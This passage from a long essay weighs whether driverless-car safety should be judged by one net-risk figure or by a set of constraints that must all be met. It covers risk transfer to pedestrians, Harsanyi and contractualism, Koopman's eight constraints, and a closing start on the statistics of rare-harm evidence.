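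Someone who cared only about total deaths would also want engineers to fix the red-light fault, because that would save another 10,000 lives a year. The disagreement is about whether the faulty cars should keep running until they are fixed. If human drivers took over for a month during the repair, about 2,500 more people would die. Koopman accepts this kind of loss in principle. He writes that public acceptance will start with cars that may save fewer lives but meet the other constraints.

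### What people will accept and what is right

Much of Koopman's case is a prediction that driverless cars will face bad headlines and political resistance if they harm a vulnerable group, whatever happens to total harm. He may be right, but the public can dislike a safe fleet or accept a dangerous one.

In *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, Slotkin (2026) argues that public opinion is a poor guide here. Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, notes that the Waymo cars that stalled in San Francisco's power cut made the news even though they hurt no one, while the deaths of roughly 115 Americans in crashes on an average day did not make the news. He attributes this double standard partly to drivers overrating their own skill, and he thinks it leads to more deaths by slowing the adoption of safer cars.

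Two surveys that Goodall reviews are consistent with this. In one, 81 percent of 504 online participants rated themselves safer than the median driver. In the other, by Liu and colleagues and also cited by Koopman and Widen, 499 residents of Tianjin, China, gave the death rates they would accept. Half would accept 0.20 deaths per 100 million miles from human drivers but only 0.028 from automated vehicles, which is 86 percent lower. The survey gave respondents a US death rate about a quarter of the real one, so the absolute figures are unreliable, but the gap between them is large. Both surveys concern overall safety rather than a shift of deaths from riders to pedestrians, so they offer no direct evidence for Koopman's forecast about risk transfer.

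Premise 1 survives this objection because it does not depend on opinions. A pedestrian gets no protection from a robotaxi's airbags, and a fire crew needs a clear street whether or not anyone is worried about fires. These interests would differ even if everyone judged risk perfectly. The objection is stronger against Premise 4. If that premise means only that the public will reject certain offsets, it is a claim about politics, and better information might change the public's mind. It can support a conclusion about what safety is only if it means that some offsets are wrong.

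### Harsanyi's theorem

There is also a mathematical argument for adding up gains and losses across people. The economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, proved that anyone who accepts certain conditions has to rank policies by a sum. The theorem treats a policy as a lottery, meaning a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states the conditions as follows:

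- For each person, the ranking of lotteries from worse to better obeys the axioms of expected utility theory. These require the ranking to be complete and consistent, and to weigh each outcome by its probability.
- The overall ranking, which takes everyone into account, obeys the same axioms.
- If lottery A is at least as good as lottery B for every person, A is at least as good overall. If A is also better for somebody, A is better overall. Economists call this condition *ex ante* Pareto, because it looks at people's prospects before anyone knows the outcome.

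Given these conditions, the overall value of a lottery *p* is

V(p) = Σᵢ Σₓ p(x) uᵢ(x)

where p(x) is the probability of outcome *x*, and uᵢ(x) is the utility of that outcome for person *i*, on a suitably chosen scale. If the scales are fixed in advance, the formula becomes a weighted sum, with one weight for each person.

Utility here has a technical meaning based on how a person's good trades off against risk. Suppose a permanently shorter commute is worth at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of death to someone. The shorter commute's utility is then about one ten-thousandth of the utility that person would lose by dying. If everyone has the same utility scale, shortening the commutes of slightly more than 10,000 such people outweighs one death.

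Harsanyi's result supports premises 2 and 3, because it gives a reason to convert everyone's interests to a common unit and let them offset one another. It conflicts with premise 4 wherever a large enough gain would make up for the loss. But it does not support using deaths per mile as the single number, because a person's utility covers everything that matters to them, including injuries, delays and ambulance response times. The theorem also does not determine how to compare one person's scale with another's, so somebody still has to choose the weights.

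The economist Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi's use of expected utility theory for the overall ranking. If two people have an equal claim to something that only one can have, the formula ranks tossing a coin no higher than giving it to one of them, though the coin seems fairer. Amartya Sen and John Weymark argued that this kind of utility does not measure well-being, so its sum would not measure what matters. Greaves defends Harsanyi against their objection on the grounds that "well-being" had no precise numerical meaning before decision theory supplied one.

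A supporter of safety constraints has a simpler reply, based on Greaves's distinction between how good an outcome is overall and what people ought to do. Harsanyi's theorem concerns how good an outcome is overall. Somebody could therefore accept the sum as the measure of overall good and still think that a company may not endanger pedestrians to increase it.

### Risk transfer as a design choice

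Engineers can shift risk between people by changing a few weights in the software that plans a car's movements, so whoever sets those weights is deciding how to divide the risk. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) describes a simulation of two such planners, one that accounted only for the risk to the car itself and one that accounted for the risk to everybody on the road. Switching to the second planner reduced the estimated risk cost for each of the other road users by 8 to 22 percent and raised the car's own by 7 to 9 percent. Risk cost is a calculated quantity, not a count of injuries, and real traffic could give different results.

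This transfer is hard to object to because riders take on a little more risk and the people around them are safer. But a rule that no group may be made less safe would forbid it if the baseline were the planner that puts riders first. Advocates of the rule avoid this by using human drivers as the baseline. Riders could then be slightly less safe than in the robotaxi that most favors them and still be much safer than in an ordinary car.

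Premise 3 has one exception, because a single number doesn't have to be a sum. A city could compare each group's injury rate with the human rate and report only the worst ratio. Gains for the other groups would not improve that number. But requiring the worst ratio to stay below 1 means requiring every group's ratio to stay below 1, which is the pass-all rule.

### Delay costs lives

In *The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and Groves (2017) compared allowing automated vehicles on sale when they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 percent safer. They used a model developed at RAND, the American policy research organisation where they worked. Its users supply the assumptions, including how much people will drive, how fast automated vehicles will spread and how quickly they will improve. The model then calculates road deaths for each year with and without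 automated vehicles. RAND says the model does not predict any of these inputs.

Kalra and Groves ran it for 500 possible futures. In the long run, waiting never led to fewer deaths, and in some futures it led to more than half a million extra. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the scenarios:

| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
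| Year of introduction | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at introduction | 10% better than human drivers | Nearly perfect |
| Time to reach 80% of US miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the early scenario, the cars are about 90 percent safer than human drivers by 2035. One reason to expect such progress is that the software learns from experience, so a large fleet should improve faster than a small one. Kalra's spouse was president of a company developing driverless vehicles at the time. RAND disclosed this and said that neither he nor his employers influenced the research.

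The calculation shows that strict requirements can lead to many extra deaths, but it can't refute premise 4. It adds up deaths as if they were interchangeable, which premise 4 denies. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* contains a similar reply, that the argument from delay assumes that saving the most lives is always the right aim. Anyone who gives that reply should also say how many extra deaths they would accept to avoid a risk transfer. In Koopman's school-crossing example, they would have to accept at least 2,500 a month.

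The large numbers also come from a long delay to the whole technology. The two scenarios differ by 520,000 lives over 20 years, an average of 26,000 for each year of waiting. A city that holds back one company's cars for a month until they can recognise a fire hose causes far fewer deaths, and perhaps almost none if a rival's cars are available.

The choice that Kalra and Groves studied is also partly out of date. Waymo's cars already have 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, so they have passed the 75 percent mark on that measure. They also don't seem to have improved at the expense of people outside the car. Waymo reports far fewer injuries to pedestrians and cyclists, though the insurers' study could not confirm the result for cyclists. If Waymo's figures are right, a ban on transferring risk to pedestrians or cyclists would not have delayed these cars.

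Kalra did not recommend releasing cars as soon as they were slightly better than people. She thought the right threshold was probably somewhere in between. She also thought a crash could provoke a backlash severe enough to stop the industry, which might cause the greatest loss of life. So even someone who wants only to minimise deaths has a practical reason to care what the public will tolerate.

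### The separateness of persons

The best-known defence of premise 4 comes from the philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he objected that utilitarians treat a society as if it were one person. It makes sense for one person to accept a painful operation for better health later, because the same person gets the benefit. But a pedestrian killed by a robotaxi does not benefit when a passenger elsewhere survives. Philosophers call this objection the separateness of persons.

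Under T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), an action is wrong if any set of principles that permits it could reasonably be rejected by somebody. To test this, one compares individuals' complaints one at a time, without adding them together. In Scanlon's example, electrical equipment has fallen on a man called Jones in a television station's transmitter room and is giving him extremely painful shocks. The station can rescue him immediately only by interrupting a World Cup match. Scanlon thinks it must do so however many people are watching, because no single viewer's disappointment is nearly as bad as Jones's suffering. Contractualism would also reject the idea that 10,000 shorter commutes could outweigh a death.

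In Goodall's example, each of the 100 additional pedestrians dies, but so would each of the 1,000 occupants if the vehicles stayed off the road. Compared one at a time, their complaints are equally strong, and in such cases Scanlon favors saving the greater number. The separateness of persons is therefore a weak reason not to accept a few deaths to save many more lives, though it is a good reason not to accept them for many small conveniences.

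The pedestrians' complaint is stronger if killing somebody is worse than failing to save somebody. The German ethics commission took a similar view of unavoidable crashes. Koopman and Widen report that it refused to offset one life against another and would not let a car sacrifice a bystander who had no part in the benefits of automation. But it accepted that reducing the number of innocent people hurt might sometimes be justified. The distinction between killing and failing to save has some force for a company, because its own product would kill the 100 pedestrians, but less for a regulator, who has to choose between two kinds of traffic that both kill people.

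Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, objects more generally that many of the principles contractualists propose are aggregation under another name. She concludes that the others work only for unusual cases, because almost everything people do puts somebody at some risk, and a strict ban on imposing risk would forbid all of it, including ordinary driving.

Koopman avoids this result by forbidding only a "substantive" increase in risk compared with human drivers. That makes the constraint workable, but somebody still has to decide how large an increase is substantive. Most people would probably accept a 1 percent increase if the cars halved all other deaths. If they would object to the same increase from cars that saved nobody, they are still weighing the loss against the gain.

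### When everyone gains in advance

A group can do worse under a new policy even though every person in the country has better prospects. In Koopman's robotaxi example, pedestrian risk triples and riders become perfectly safe. But most people both walk and ride. Let *w* be a person's present risk of dying on foot and *r* the risk of dying in a vehicle. The person's total risk changes from *w* + *r* to 3*w*, which is an improvement if

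3w < w + r, or w < r/2

Anyone for whom walking accounts for less than a third of their present risk would therefore be safer. Pedestrians make up about 19 percent of US road deaths, so a person with an average mix of walking and riding would be considerably safer. A rule that protects pedestrians as a category would exclude this fleet even if nobody in the country faced a higher total risk. Koopman's example therefore depends on the detail that the pedestrians cannot afford to ride, because they face three times the old risk on foot and get little or none of the benefit.

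The school-crossing example changes similarly when risk is measured over a lifetime, because everyone is a child at some point. If the population and the death rates stay constant, a newborn's lifetime chance of dying on the road is proportional to the number of deaths each year, so a drop from 40,000 deaths to 10,000 would cut it by three-quarters. Each victim would lose perhaps 70 years of life, more than most people who die on the roads today, for a total of 700,000 years. Today's deaths exceed that total if the victims lose more than 17.5 years on average. Parents choosing for a newborn would have reason to prefer the driverless fleet, though they would have even more reason to demand a fix for the red-light fault.

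Better prospects for everyone may not be enough to justify a policy. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, imagine two children, Adam and Bill, who will go blind without treatment. Their benefactor, Teresa, can give both children the same one of two medicines. One leaves each child with a considerable visual impairment, which has a utility of 0.8. The other restores perfect vision to one child (utility 1) and leaves the other with a severe impairment (0.65), with an equal chance of either child being the lucky one. Each child's expected utility from the gamble is

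0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.825

which is higher than 0.8, so the gamble is the better prospect for both.

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think Teresa should choose the equal medicine. She gives extra weight to whoever ends up worst off, so she would choose it if she knew that Bill would be the unlucky one, and also if she knew that it would be Adam. Since she already knows what she would decide with full information, she should decide that way now. If Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve are right, Harsanyi's third condition is false in cases like this one.

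Contractualists disagree about the same issue. Johann Frick would judge a mass vaccination by each child's chances beforehand, even when a few children are certain to die of it. Rüger argues that contractualists should focus mainly on how people actually end up.

On the roads, though, looking at outcomes helps the opponents of net risk less than it might seem to. The worst off are the dead, so someone who gives the worst off extra weight would still choose the robotaxis in Koopman's example, where 22,566 people die compared with 40,000 under human driving. The result could change if pedestrians were already poorer and deserved extra weight for that reason. A weight above 2.2 would then be enough to reject the fleet, but a weighted score can include such a weight.

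Premise 4 is most convincing when the losers' harm is much worse than anything the gainers avoid, or when particular people can expect from the start to lose and have no share in the benefit. The case against a trade is weak when it saves more lives than it takes and gives everyone a better chance of survival.

### Which groups count

A constraint against risk transfer must specify whose risk may not increase. According to Koopman and Widen, the European Commission's 2020 report on the ethics of automated vehicles recommends that no category of road user should face more harm, even if overall harm falls. Koopman's own term, "identifiable road user demographic", is broader. He and Widen list ten groups that might qualify: road workers, people with sensory impairments, people with restricted mobility, children, the elderly, pedestrians, cyclists, wearers of distinctive ethnic clothing, people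 with darker skin and historically disadvantaged groups.

Taken literally, a rule that no group may lose would forbid almost every change to the roads, including a new traffic light, because somebody can always find a group that has lost. Suppose a new fleet kills 9 people in a city where human drivers would have killed 12. Unless all 9 would have died anyway, the fleet has killed someone who would otherwise have lived. If that person was a cyclist over 60 on a particular street at dusk, then older cyclists there at that hour are worse off.

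Most of the ten groups on Koopman and Widen's list can overlap, which allows up to 576 combinations even after excluding impossible ones, such as a person who is both a child and elderly, or both on foot and on a bicycle. Some of these combinations would probably show a real increase in risk even with perfect data, and many more would appear to show one by chance if the data were limited.

The choice of denominator can also change which groups appear worse off. Goodall's figures for US buses somewhat resemble those in Koopman's robotaxi example. Per mile travelled, bus passengers die about one-nineteenth as often as people in cars. But buses kill 1.6 people outside the vehicle for every 100 million miles they drive, twice the rate for cars. A strict constraint on harm to outsiders per vehicle mile would ban buses. Per hour, however, buses kill slightly fewer outsiders than cars do, and a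 bus carrying more than twice as many people as a car kills fewer outsiders per passenger mile. Buses also spend more of their time on crowded city streets. People can accept buses and object to robotaxis without being inconsistent, but they need to say which rate they mean.

One way to limit the list is to include a group only if belonging to it makes a person more likely to be harmed. If a car's cameras detect people in dark clothing less reliably, the design puts those people at greater risk, and engineers can try to reduce that risk. The cyclist on one street at dusk may have just been unlucky. Koopman's idea of a risk hot spot, a pattern of incidents with a common characteristic, is similar, but the common characteristic could be a coincidence unless someone identifies the cause. This test would rule out accidental groups but leave many real ones, since any detection system works better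 on some people than on others.

Whether a group is defined by a role or by a lasting trait also matters. Most pedestrians also ride in cars, so safer rides can offset the added risk they face on foot. A blind person is blind in every role, and may face more added risk as a pedestrian than safer rides can offset. Checking risk by the European Commission's categories would reveal a car that endangered pedestrians in general, but could miss one that endangered blind pedestrians while making other pedestrians safer.

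## Safety as a set of constraints that must all be met

A blind pedestrian, a fire crew and a passenger need different things from a driverless car. Koopman's alternative to a single number is to write down each need as a limit and accept only the cars that stay within all the limits. This is the pass-all rule. If *m*₁ to *m*ₙ are the measurements for a car *x*, and *k*₁ to *k*ₙ are the limits, then

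x is acceptable if and only if mᵢ(x) ≤ kᵢ for every i from 1 to n

For measurements where higher is better, such as the share of stopped school buses that a car recognises, the inequality points the other way.

Each measurement keeps its own unit, so nobody has to decide how many blocked ambulances are as bad as one death. Adding a constraint can only shrink the set of acceptable cars. Listing the same constraint twice changes nothing, whereas a harm that appears twice in a weighted score counts double.

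The rule does not rank the cars that pass. A city with several acceptable fleets could still pick the one with the lowest net risk. Koopman allows this but doesn't require it. Once a car meets every constraint, he sees no reason to hold it back until it improves.

### Satisficing

The idea of accepting whatever meets a set of thresholds comes from the economist Herbert Simon, who called it satisficing. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he argued that people rarely have the information or computing power to find the best option. Someone selling a house might decide that $15,000 is enough and take the first offer that reaches it. When an outcome has several components, Simon's rule counts it as satisfactory only if the value Vᵢ of every component *i* meets its threshold kᵢ (Vᵢ ≥ kᵢ), which is the pass-all rule for measurements where higher is better. In one of his cases, the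 components are the pay-offs of different people in a group, who resemble Koopman's stakeholders.

But Simon used thresholds because a decision-maker usually has no set of weights for comparing the components. He accepted that somebody who had the weights could rank the options by a weighted sum. Koopman thinks a weighted sum would be the wrong approach even with perfect weights. Satisficing therefore supports the more modest claim that thresholds are a sensible way to decide while nobody knows the right weights, but not the moral claim that some losses can't be offset.

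Simon also expected that people who search for a while and find nothing satisfactory will lower their thresholds until something qualifies. A homeowner who does this bears the loss, but a car maker that relaxed its limit on pedestrian injuries because its car couldn't meet it would impose the loss on other people.

Koopman illustrates his version with people in a sealed room, who need both air and water and can't make up for a lack of one with more of the other. The example works because lacking either is fatal, but for most safety constraints, a car that misses the limit by 1 percent is almost as good as one that just meets it.

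### Constraints in engineering

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) that accidents happen when a system lacks the constraints needed to keep its parts from interacting dangerously, or fails to enforce them. Those parts include managers and regulators as well as machinery. She also argued that many accidents in complex systems involve no broken part. Software on the Mars Polar Lander, for instance, took noise from a sensor as a sign that the spacecraft had landed. Each component had worked as designed, but nobody had allowed for how the components would interact.

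Her example of a chemical reactor shows how a constraint becomes an instruction. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and the flow of cooling water into a condenser. The plant's safety constraint was that water must be flowing whenever catalyst starts to flow. For the software, this meant always opening the water valve before the catalyst valve, an instruction that a programmer can implement and a tester can check.

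Many constraints on driverless cars are harder to check. Each run of the reactor either follows the right order or doesn't, but a limit on pedestrian injuries applies to a whole fleet over millions of miles, so no single trip can show whether the fleet meets it. Koopman and Widen want limits both on what each car does and on the pattern that emerges across a fleet. Leveson's theory helps most with the individual car and doesn't address how to divide risk fairly between pedestrians and passengers.

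### Two ethics reports

A positive balance of risks is only one of the requirements in the 20 rules of the German Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017). Others require cars to drive defensively and pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users, and forbid software from choosing between victims by age, sex or physical condition. Under another, automated driving is justifiable only if cyberattacks would not do enough harm to permanently destroy people's confidence in road transport. Koopman and Widen observe that industry discussions usually single out the risk balance and omit the other requirements.

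The commission's rules go further than satisficing, though. Its stated aim was to reduce harm until none remained, and it wanted even makers that met every threshold to keep improving cars already on the road where this was technically possible and reasonable.

*Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), by an expert group advising the European Commission, would ban extra risk for any category of road user. It would not allow cleaner air or lighter traffic to offset an increase in harm. It would also apply the ban separately to every new model and every update, so a good average across a company's vehicles would not be enough.

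The group also wanted to reduce existing inequalities. If cyclists suffer a large share of road deaths for the time they spend on the road, regulators could require cars to slow down near them or give them more room, as long as total harm to other road users did not rise above its current level. A car that left cyclists as safe as they are today would satisfy a ban on risk transfer but could fail this requirement.

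### Koopman and Widen's definitions

Koopman and Widen turned these ideas into a set of definitions, which they offered as a start for discussion. The central four, three of them in shortened form, are:

- A loss is any adverse outcome, including injury to people or animals, damage to property, the environment or the system itself, and harmful side effects on society.
- Risk is the probability of a loss, or of a pattern of losses, combined with how much the consequences matter to stakeholders.
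- A safety constraint is "a limitation imposed on risk or other aspects of the system by stakeholder requirements".
- A system is acceptable if it meets all its safety constraints, as shown by a safety case.

Under these definitions, a robotaxi that blocks a fire engine has caused a loss even if nobody is hurt, and regardless of who is to blame. The words "other aspects of the system" allow constraints that have nothing to do with probability, such as a ban on programming a car to roll through stop signs. Absence of unreasonable risk and positive risk balance can still be included as constraints. Koopman and Widen also advise against using the word "safe" on its own, because it obscures who finds the system acceptable.

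The definition of risk includes patterns because similar incidents may matter more as a group than individually. Of the 74 incidents that San Francisco's fire department reported, 11 happened in or near the Tenderloin, a small, poor district. Koopman and Widen call this concerning. They also note that the district is among the busiest in the country for emergency calls, which could explain the concentration without any fault in the cars. Distinguishing a harmful pattern from an expected one would require comparing the district's share of incidents, 15 percent, with its share of the fire department's calls.

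The definition of a safety constraint does not exclude unreasonable demands. A taxi drivers' union could demand a ban on all driverless cars, and on a literal reading that would be a safety constraint. Some body with legal authority has to decide which demands count. The definitions are also compatible with the view Koopman and Widen oppose, that a positive risk balance is enough, because a car that had one would be acceptable if stakeholders asked for nothing else. Their disagreement with that view is therefore mostly about which constraints to include.

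### Eight constraints

Koopman's 2026 essay proposes eight constraints. The table groups them by kind and, for each, gives an example of a fleet that would fail despite causing less harm per mile than human drivers.

| Kind | Constraint | What it requires | A fleet that would fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total rates | Positive risk balance | No more harm than comparable human-driven vehicles | None, because this is the same test |
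| Total rates | Net transport system risk | No increase in harm per person from all transport | Safer cars that draw passengers away from much safer trains |
| Distribution of harm | Lack of risk transfer | No substantive increase in risk for an identifiable group | Cars that save passengers but injure more cyclists |
| Specific defects | Absence of unreasonable risk | No unresolved defect of a type that leads to a recall | Cars that repeatedly drive into flood water |
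| Driving behaviour | Defensive driving | Ability to avoid crashes like a competent commercial driver | Cars that see someone else run a red light, have time to stop and don't |
| Driving behaviour | Road rule conformance | No breach of the rules without a justification | Cars that roll through stop signs when the way looks clear |
| Driving behaviour | Non-negligence | Nothing that could cost a human driver their licence | Cars that now and then drive recklessly |
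| Development process | Standards conformance | Development that follows the industry's safety and security standards | Cars with a good record whose maker skipped the required hazard analysis |

The constraint on the transport system measures harm per person because total harm can rise even when cars are safer per mile. If driverless cars caused 20 percent less harm per mile than the cars they replaced but people travelled 30 percent further, total harm would rise by 4 percent (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04).

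A reader of the essay objected that some of those miles would be trips that people couldn't make before. The reader added that an enforced 40 mph limit on interstate highways would also reduce crashes, but society would not accept it. This is a good objection to a strict limit on harm per person. If blind people began to travel as much as everyone else, total harm might rise slightly even though they were better off. The objection is weaker against counting the harm that results when passengers leave trains and buses, and the reader agreed that this harm should count.

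Absence of unreasonable risk has a narrower meaning in this list than in ISO 26262. Koopman bases it on regulators' practice of ordering a recall when they can link a pattern of incidents to a particular fault. He imagines a city where every driverless car drives about as well as an average 18-year-old. The cars have no single fault that a recall could fix, but they misjudge situations more often than mature drivers do. The fleet could meet the constraint on defects and still have a worse crash rate than the drivers it replaced. Conversely, mishandling flood water is a specific fault that hardly affects the crash rate, so neither the defect test nor the crash-rate test can replace the other.

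The behavioural constraints partly overlap. A car that runs a red light for no good reason breaks a road rule and may also have driven negligently, and a recall could follow. Under the pass-all rule, this overlap doesn't distort the verdict. It is harder to decide what it means for a fleet to lose its licence. In many places, human drivers lose theirs after a certain number of penalty points. If each car in a fleet of 3,650 committed one punishable offence every ten years, the fleet would commit one a day. Treating the fleet as one driver would ban it within weeks, while treating each car as a separate driver would let the same software fault recur in thousands of cars. Koopman acknowledges the problem but does not resolve it.

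The list has no entry for blocked fire engines, although Koopman and Widen opened their case for new definitions with that problem. It would have to come under recallable defects or the rule about giving way to emergency vehicles. In their earlier paper on net risk, they asked how much such disruption should count in the comparison with human drivers and in other safety metrics. A city that cares about its fire service would do better to set a separate constraint for blocked fire engines.

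### Making a demand checkable

"Driverless cars must not endanger pedestrians" is a reasonable demand, but nobody could test a car against it. A testable version has to specify what to count, who or what the count covers, what to compare it with, what the limit is, how strong the evidence must be, where and when the constraint applies, and who must act on the result. The table does this for three demands, using illustrative limits.

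| | Pedestrian risk | Red lights | Blocked fire engines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Crashes that injure a pedestrian, per million miles | Entries into a junction after the light turns red, per million lights passed | Delays of more than 30 seconds to a fire engine, per 10 million miles |
| Population | Everyone on foot, with a separate count for wheelchair users | Every car in the fleet, occupied or empty | All fire engines answering emergency calls |
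| Comparison | Human drivers on the same streets | None; the limit is fixed | None; the limit is fixed |
| Limit | No higher than the human rate | 1, not counting listed exceptions | 1 |
| Required confidence | 95 percent | 95 percent | 95 percent |
| Operating domain | City streets in the service area | All working traffic lights in the service area | The whole service area, at all hours |
| Responsible person | The maker's head of safety, who can stop a release | The same person, who reviews every entry within a week | A duty manager whom fire dispatchers can always reach |

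Two of the rows draw on the European experts' report. Bonnefon and colleagues asked makers, regulators and researchers to agree on measurements and benchmarks together. They also recommended a shared map of who must do what, because in a large network of companies each may assume that another is responsible. The maker should publish the completed table before it has any results, since otherwise it could choose the limits after seeing which ones its cars meet. In a talk on trust in the industry, Koopman (2024) recommended stating the release criteria in advance and then tracking the measurements.

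**Pedestrian risk.** This constraint is the easiest of the three to check because a human baseline exists. Waymo's fleet had 7 pedestrian injury crashes, compared with 93 expected from human drivers. Even the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval for Waymo's count, about 14, is less than a sixth of the human figure. If Waymo's baseline is right, its fleet easily meets the constraint for pedestrians as a whole.

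Calculating the separate count for wheelchair users would require knowing how often human drivers injure them on the same streets, and Waymo's published comparison has no such category. Waymo's total also combines many software versions, so it would not satisfy Bonnefon and colleagues, who want each update to meet the requirement. Determining how much driving it would take to prove that each update meets the requirement for each group is a separate statistical problem.

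Zero is the obvious limit for running red lights, though no driving record, however long, can prove that a car will never misread a signal. Koopman and Widen ask for a "vanishingly small" amount of negligent driving. It helps to separate policy from mistakes, because a manufacturer can promise never to program its cars to run red lights and apply the numerical limit only to errors of perception. Tesla recalled a driver-assistance system that was programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph, and an inspector could have found this policy without waiting for a crash. Inspection is harder when a car has learned to drive from examples, because no engineer wrote down the rule it follows.

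The constraint also needs a list of exceptions. A car might have to cross a red light to let an ambulance through or because a police officer waves it on. Bonnefon and colleagues would consider allowing a car to break a rule for the sake of safety if it can explain the decision afterwards, but never for comfort or speed. For the red-light constraint, the car must therefore record why it crossed, and the reviewer must be able to reject the reason. The software's order of priorities should determine which rule gives way when two conflict on the road.

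In *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?*, a set of slides on safety terminology, Koopman (2025) asked how a design team could assign a consequence to blocking a fire engine. Koopman and Widen think it more practical to write a rule for the car's behaviour. In one of their examples, the car leaves the travel lanes whenever a fire engine with its siren and lights on is nearby, regardless of its own estimate of the collision risk. In another, it avoids a street where a robotaxi is already stuck.

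Engineers can test such rules on a closed track. They also need to count delays, because a car could obey the rule and still block a fire engine, for example on a street with nowhere to pull over. No good human baseline exists for these delays, so the table uses a fixed limit.

Setting a constraint still requires judgement about harm. Someone has to decide that a delay of 30 seconds is acceptable and 60 is not, which depends on what happens to people while they wait. But a fire department can make that decision in terms it understands, and the maker can't later argue that fewer rear-end collisions make up for the delays. This is a stronger argument for constraints than the analogy with air and water, because it holds even if every harm could in principle be added into one total.

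### Whether risk needs a new definition

Nolte and colleagues agree with Koopman and Widen about much of the problem but doubt that the definition of risk needed replacing. The risk-management standard ISO 31000 has the broadest existing definition, "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and an objective can be anything a stakeholder cares about. Even the usual technical definition covers blocked ambulances if "harm" includes violations of people's values. They think the new term "loss" mainly moves the complexity to a different word, and that it describes the effects of harm, whereas the harm itself is the violation of what somebody needs or values.

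Koopman and Widen had anticipated the suggestion that engineers could read the old definitions more broadly. They replied that a company trying to comply at low cost will choose the narrowest reading it can defend, and that a standard should state what it means. The review by Nolte and colleagues gives this reply some support. It found that neither UN nor EU regulations for automated vehicles explicitly allow a broader notion of safety, so it remains unclear how makers should deal with anything beyond accident statistics. It also found that Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 covers inconvenience to the public as well as injury and traffic offences, without defining risk. Clear wording about which harms count seems to matter more than whether the text calls them harms or losses.

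The two pairs of terms are also associated with different ways of deciding. Nolte and colleagues treat physical wellbeing, mobility and legality as values that people rank by importance and designers must balance. If a car stops in front of a fire station because its software can't determine how to proceed, Nolte and colleagues would weigh the passenger's protection against the needs of the fire crew and the people waiting for it. They want makers to document the reasons for such trade-offs. Koopman and Widen would set a limit on blocking the station and reject the car if it exceeded that limit.

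Choosing one vocabulary doesn't determine which method is better, since an engineer could define harm as Nolte and colleagues do and still apply the pass-all rule to each value. It is hard to set the limits without some balancing, because a car that is never allowed to stop in a lane might have to keep moving when its sensors can't detect its surroundings properly. Once the limits are set, outsiders can enforce a fixed constraint more easily than a documented judgement, because they only have to check the result.

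### An unfinished list

Bonnefon and colleagues describe their recommendations as not exhaustive. Koopman expects further constraints, including passenger comfort, service for people with restricted mobility and the maker's profitability, though profitability has little to do with safety. The list he published with Widen in 2024 had six items, including ethical and equity concerns, which covered matters such as openness about crashes. His 2026 list drops that item and adds the effect on the whole transport system. In his slides on safety terminology, he also asked whether makers should accept a constraint based on whether the public think they would have avoided each crash themselves.

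If the list of constraints is incomplete, a car can meet them all and still be dangerous in a way that nobody thought of. A single number has the same weakness, since it leaves out any harm its designers didn't count. But requiring a car to meet every constraint makes the verdict more sensitive to additions. A new item in a weighted score usually shifts the total a little, while a new constraint can make an acceptable fleet unacceptable, so a determined opponent could keep proposing more constraints.

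One way to limit this is to fix the list of constraints for each release and revise it on set dates, with a published reason for every addition. A fire department that discovers a new problem could then add a constraint for the next release. A regulator would still need the power to stop the cars at once if a danger were too serious to wait.

### Vague limits

Koopman uses vague terms, such as a "substantive" increase in risk, a "competent" driver and a "reasonable" deviation from the rules. The vagueness is partly deliberate, because he presents the eight items as examples and expects stakeholders to have a say in the exact limits. But a manufacturer needs a number in place of "substantive". If "substantive" meant more than 10 percent, and every car in the US were driverless, the constraint would permit about 750 more pedestrian deaths a year than in 2022.

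Some of the eight constraints are easier to make precise than others. A limit on risk transfer needs a list of groups and a percentage. Absence of unreasonable risk depends on what a regulator would recall, which US regulators usually decide only after incidents have accumulated. Negligence depends partly on courts, which decide case by case what a careful driver would have done. Courts can apply such terms because they judge one event after it has happened. A company has to decide before releasing a car, so it can only check these constraints approximately, for instance by testing for every fault that has led to a recall.

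### Standards as evidence

Conformance to industry standards fits least well in the list because it is evidence of safety rather than part of it. If two cars behave identically in every situation, they pose the same risk to pedestrians, even if only one comes from a company that followed ISO 26262. Following the standard provides a reason to expect that a car will behave well. Koopman and Widen themselves defended conformance in 2024 as a way to justify predictions about crash rates that nobody could yet measure.

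Koopman and Widen's definition of "acceptable" already allows for evidence of conformance to standards, because a safety case has to show that the system meets its constraints. Making conformance a constraint as well would exclude a car whose maker proved its safety by another sound method. Koopman and Widen could answer that outsiders have no practical way to confirm that a different method is sound, and that the standards in question specify how to analyse hazards but not which technology to use.

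That answer is most persuasive before release, when there is no crash record. Once a fleet has driven hundreds of millions of miles, conformance adds little to what is known about common kinds of crash. It still matters for failures that can't be seen in that record, such as a faulty update that reaches every car on the same night. So a regulator could reasonably make conformance a condition of release, while keeping it separate from the constraints on how the car affects people.

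## Checking several thresholds with limited evidence

Under the pass-all rule, a maker needs separate evidence for every constraint. Data showing that its cars rarely rear-end anyone can't make up for missing data about pedestrians. The maker therefore has to wait until it can show that its cars meet the constraint that is hardest to prove, which can take a very long time when the harm is rare.

### The rule of three

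Suppose a fleet has driven *n* miles and nobody has died. Its true death rate could still be well above zero, because even a dangerous fleet can be lucky for a while. If deaths occur independently and at a constant rate of *r* per mile, the probability of no deaths in *n* miles is

P(no deaths) = e^(−rn)

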